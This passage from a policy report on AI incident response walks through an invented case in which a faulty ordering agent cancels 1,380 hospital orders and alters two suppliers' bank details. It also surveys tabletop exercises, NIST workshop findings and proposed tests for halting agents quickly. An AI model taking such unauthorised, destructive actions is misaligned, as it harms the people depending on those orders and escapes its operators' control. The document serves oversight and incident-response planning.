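| 12 (10:00) | The small host's day staff answered at 08:00, found 40 copies of the new version and stopped them | Some hospitals have not read the correction and think their orders are safe | The developer corrects its 04:00 report: 40 more copies were running until 08:00 | The authority rings hospitals that use the small host, so they can check their orders before the lorries leave at noon |
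| 24 (22:00) | The agent cancelled 1,380 orders, and staff have restored nearly all of them | The agent only cancelled orders. It also changed two suppliers' bank details | The developer sends a one-day report to the authority and all 900 customers | The new version stays off until someone outside the team responsible has checked it |

The unanswered phone did more damage than the false lead. Of the 480 orders the agent cancelled after 23:00, 120 were at the large host during the two hours when responders were looking for a thief, and 360 were at the small host.

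Revoking the password helped because it stopped the agent at the 200 customers that used the connector. An easy, reversible step can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong. But the fall in cancellations made the theft look more likely, and nobody questioned that explanation until the clinic complained. The authority could assign one person to look for cases that the favoured explanation doesn't cover.

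The developer should have written at 04:00 that it had stopped all 260 copies it had checked, and that nobody had checked the small host. The authority knew that the host had not answered, so it should also have kept asking for hourly updates until somebody reached the host.

At 23:00, the developer could have switched off only the agent's ability to cancel orders at the large host. Tech Policy Press (2024) lists disabling a single feature among the steps a developer can take before withdrawing a model, along with blocking particular users and limiting how often they can use it. Switching off cancellations would have prevented the 120 at that host, even if the developer didn't know the cause. Customers could still have placed orders through the agent, so by the earlier break-even calculation the step would have been worth taking even if a real incident had seemed unlikely.

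### What governments and companies have rehearsed

In June 2024, the US government held its first exercise with companies on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. CyberScoop reported that 15 companies took part. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA did not disclose what the simulated incident was.

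The agency has since published the scenario. It also held a second exercise, which tested a draft playbook on AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The exercises' four published aims are mostly about sharing information and improving response plans, and none mentions timing a response or halting a system.

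CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the resulting playbook as guidance on voluntarily sharing AI-related cybersecurity information with the agency and its partners. Raunak and Cihon took their working definition of an attack on an AI system from the playbook. The definition covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, or of other systems and information connected to it. The ordering agent does not fit this definition well, because nobody had attacked it. The playbook would have been most useful at 23:00, when responders thought they were dealing with a thief.

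More recent exercises have put officials in charge of a national crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the officials could no longer contain the problem by pressuring one company.

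Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They didn't know how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they couldn't work out what to protect first. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks and whatever other information it chose to share. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help. Officials found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

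These findings support agreeing on thresholds and compiling a register in advance, but they are the impressions of at most 60 people, and some follow from how the organisers wrote the scenario. One of the organisers, UK AISI, evaluates models itself, so it has an interest in concluding that governments need independent technical capacity. The finding that thresholds are difficult is more persuasive, since the difficulty came up in all three sessions and the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had a similar problem.

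The research organisation RAND has run similar exercises in the United States. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which a simulated National Security Council advised the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants on the misuse of AI to create biological threats. In Canada, the Privy Council Office helped to run a full-day exercise in spring 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to start work immediately on the hardest scenarios.

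Exercises for ministers and their advisers tend to start once somebody has recognised a crisis and called a meeting. In the real incidents of 2026, most of the delay came before that point. Governments also need to rehearse the earlier stage, when a duty officer gets an odd phone call at 23:00 and has to decide whom to ring.

AI companies hold exercises too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry told Curi they expect a major event within six to twelve months, yet the planning she describes focuses mainly on educating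 members of Congress. This planning could help a company survive the political reaction but would do little to shorten the incident.

### The gaps that NIST's workshop found

On 14 May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. In its summary, NIST says future work should update its main guide to cybersecurity incidents, explore new resources to help developers prepare, and improve monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. The federal practices published in October already address some of these areas.

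According to the abstract NIST published for his talk, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that existing response plans still apply to agents but fail at four points.

| Stage | What Lambros says changes with agents | In the invented incident |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Warning signs move into the model's reasoning | The agent may have written that it took an order for a duplicate |
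| Containment | Responders must limit what the agent is authorised to do, rather than which part of the network it can reach | Switching off cancellations would have worked better than isolating a machine |
| Recovery | The operator must show that the system is under control again, as well as repair it | Restoring the orders would not show that the new version was safe |
| Investigation | Nobody can reproduce what the agent did unless the operator was already recording the conditions | Engineers would need the exact version, instructions and order records from that night |

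Lambros works for a company that sells security for agents, but speakers from other organisations described related problems. James Perry, who leads incident response at CrowdStrike, said AI infrastructure is short-lived and often unlogged. Robert Saul of AWS said responders may have to choose between stopping an agent halfway through a task, going back to an older model version and isolating a database that other systems depend on. The engineers and data scientists who know a model's history may never have worked on an incident response, so he wants companies to include them in exercises.

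Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University found that records of AI failures contain too little about the systems involved and rely on second-hand accounts. She recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports. According to the keynote slides, also on NIST's website, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. Exercises based only on published incidents will therefore miss many of the ways agents fail.

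In its slides, which NIST also published, the Frontier Model Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The invented incident illustrates this, since the developer notified the authority within an hour but the agent kept cancelling orders for another nine hours. The Forum, whose members are developers, also opposes deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. That is a good reason to allow several weeks for the final report, but not to delay the first notice, which needs no analysis.

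Better equipment would also help. Raunak and Cihon quote the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for including AI in the "fly-away kits" that response teams take to an incident. A kit could contain a downloadable model the team has already tested on real attack logs, so investigators don't run into the refusals that Hugging Face encountered in July.

### Preserving evidence before interpreting it

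The August 2026 proposal for the first 72 hours is the most detailed plan so far for the period these exercises mostly skip. Its author published it as an early draft to invite criticism. Its stages may overlap.

| Period | Main task |
|---|---|
| Hours 0 to 6 | Preserve the evidence, and pause access where possible |
| Hours 6 to 24 | Have an independent evaluator check the developer's account |
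| Hours 24 to 48 | Let experts assess the consequences, and let officials decide whether to halt access or warn others |
| Hours 48 to 72 | Tell the public what they need to know, and keep back details that would help someone repeat the incident |

Preserving evidence first makes sense because it takes minutes and a lost log may be impossible to recover. In the invented incident, the engineer copied the log at 22:00, while still thinking a staff member had made a mistake. The copy recorded which version was running, so it was useful three hours later, when responders had a better explanation.

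But responders can't put off interpretation for six hours if an agent is causing harm, because they need some idea of the cause to know what to stop. The proposal does allow for an early pause. The larger problem is that its schedule has officials deciding on the second day whether to halt access. By then, the vaccines in the cold stores would have spoiled and the hospitals' lorries would have left. The schedule better suits a developer that finds a model producing dangerous hacking code during a test, when the urgent question is whether the code works.

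Under the proposal, the developer should also separate what it has observed from what it infers, rank the possible explanations and say how confident it is in each. If the developer had written "60% stolen password, 25% fault in the new version, 15% something else" at 23:00, the authority would have had a reason to ask which customers had the new version.

The developer has the fastest access to the evidence but also a stake in the explanation. It would have preferred to find a theft rather than a fault in a model it had released three hours earlier, so even honest engineers could have investigated the theft first. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, notes that developers may not always report the incidents they identify, and cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while". One anonymous remark is weak evidence of how often this occurs, but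 it suggests that an authority needs sources other than the developer.

Under the proposal, an evaluator would have secure access to the evidence and the standing to challenge the developer. This would be hard to arrange from scratch within a day. The outside review of the OpenAI incident appeared more than a month after the company disclosed the attack. An evaluator would need a signed contract, security clearance and a working account before an incident began. In the first few hours, hosts and customers can provide a quicker check. The clinic, for example, disproved the theft just by reporting that it had never used the connector.

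### Tests of readiness

A company can have a good written plan and still be unable to follow it. The targets below are rough proposals. The authority would agree on the arrangements for each test with one senior person at the company, who would keep them secret from the staff involved.

| Test | Target | How a company could game it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to list every running copy of a model | 30 minutes | Leave out research copies or small hosts | Ask a host to start an extra copy, and see whether it appears on the list |
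| Share of night calls answered within 15 minutes | 95% | Pay a call centre to answer | Count only calls that reach someone who may stop the system |
| Time to complete a real halt | 15 minutes | Choose an easy task, and stop the clock when the command goes out | Let the authority choose the task, and stop the clock when the host sees no more activity |
| Time to find a planted detail in the logs | 1 hour | Keep few logs, so that searching them is quick | Plant details of different ages, and count any that the search misses |
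| Share of planted serious alerts that lead to a first notice within an hour | 90% | Send a notice about everything | Also count notices about alerts that staff could easily have explained |
| Share of recipients who know about a correction after 30 minutes | 95% | Send the original to fewer people | Choose the recipients beforehand, then ring some and ask for the latest figure |

Running an extra copy tests the list better than comparing it with another company's records. In the invented incident, the developer and the large host would both have listed the same 260 copies, so comparing their records would have made the list look complete. The extra copy should therefore sometimes run at a small host.

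Even a high answer rate for night calls may not be enough. If an authority needs to reach five organisations and each answers nine times out of ten, all five will answer on only 59% of nights. If each has a deputy who also answers nine times out of ten, the figure rises to 95%. Both figures assume the failures are independent, which they won't be on a public holiday. A small sample can also mislead, because a company that answers 19 out of 20 test calls could plausibly have a true answer rate as low as 75%.

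The rehearsal has to include a real halt, because talking through one doesn't test whether the command works. On 19 July, OpenAI needed more than five hours to begin stopping ExploitGym. An authority could start with research tasks, where a needless halt does little harm. For a public product, the developer could halt the agent for a few volunteer customers who have another way to do the work. Halting it quickly for them doesn't prove that the developer could halt it for everyone, so the authority should gradually increase the number of customers.

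The one real benchmark for searching logs is Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* dates to nine days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. If the review took all nine days, it covered about 650 runs an hour. Anthropic was looking for a type of behaviour, which takes much longer than searching for an exact address, so one hour is a reasonable target for finding a planted detail. At least one planted detail should be more than two months old, because Anthropic needed records of that age to find the false police tip.

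Penalties for low scores would encourage companies to game the tests, but with no consequences they would have little reason to improve. The authority could instead require a company that fails a test to fix the problem and retake the test within a month. The authority should also take the tests that apply to it, starting with its own night line.

People who pass each test separately may still be unable to do everything on the same night. Once a year, the authority could rehearse a full incident without warning, with real phone calls, and score it by the damage the imaginary agent does. The responders in the ordering example would score 1,380 cancelled orders. If they had switched off cancellations at both hosts by 23:00, they would have scored 900. To get below that, they would have to notice the problem sooner. Players could improve their score by remembering last year's script, so each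 year the organiser should change the cause, the false lead and the firm that doesn't answer.
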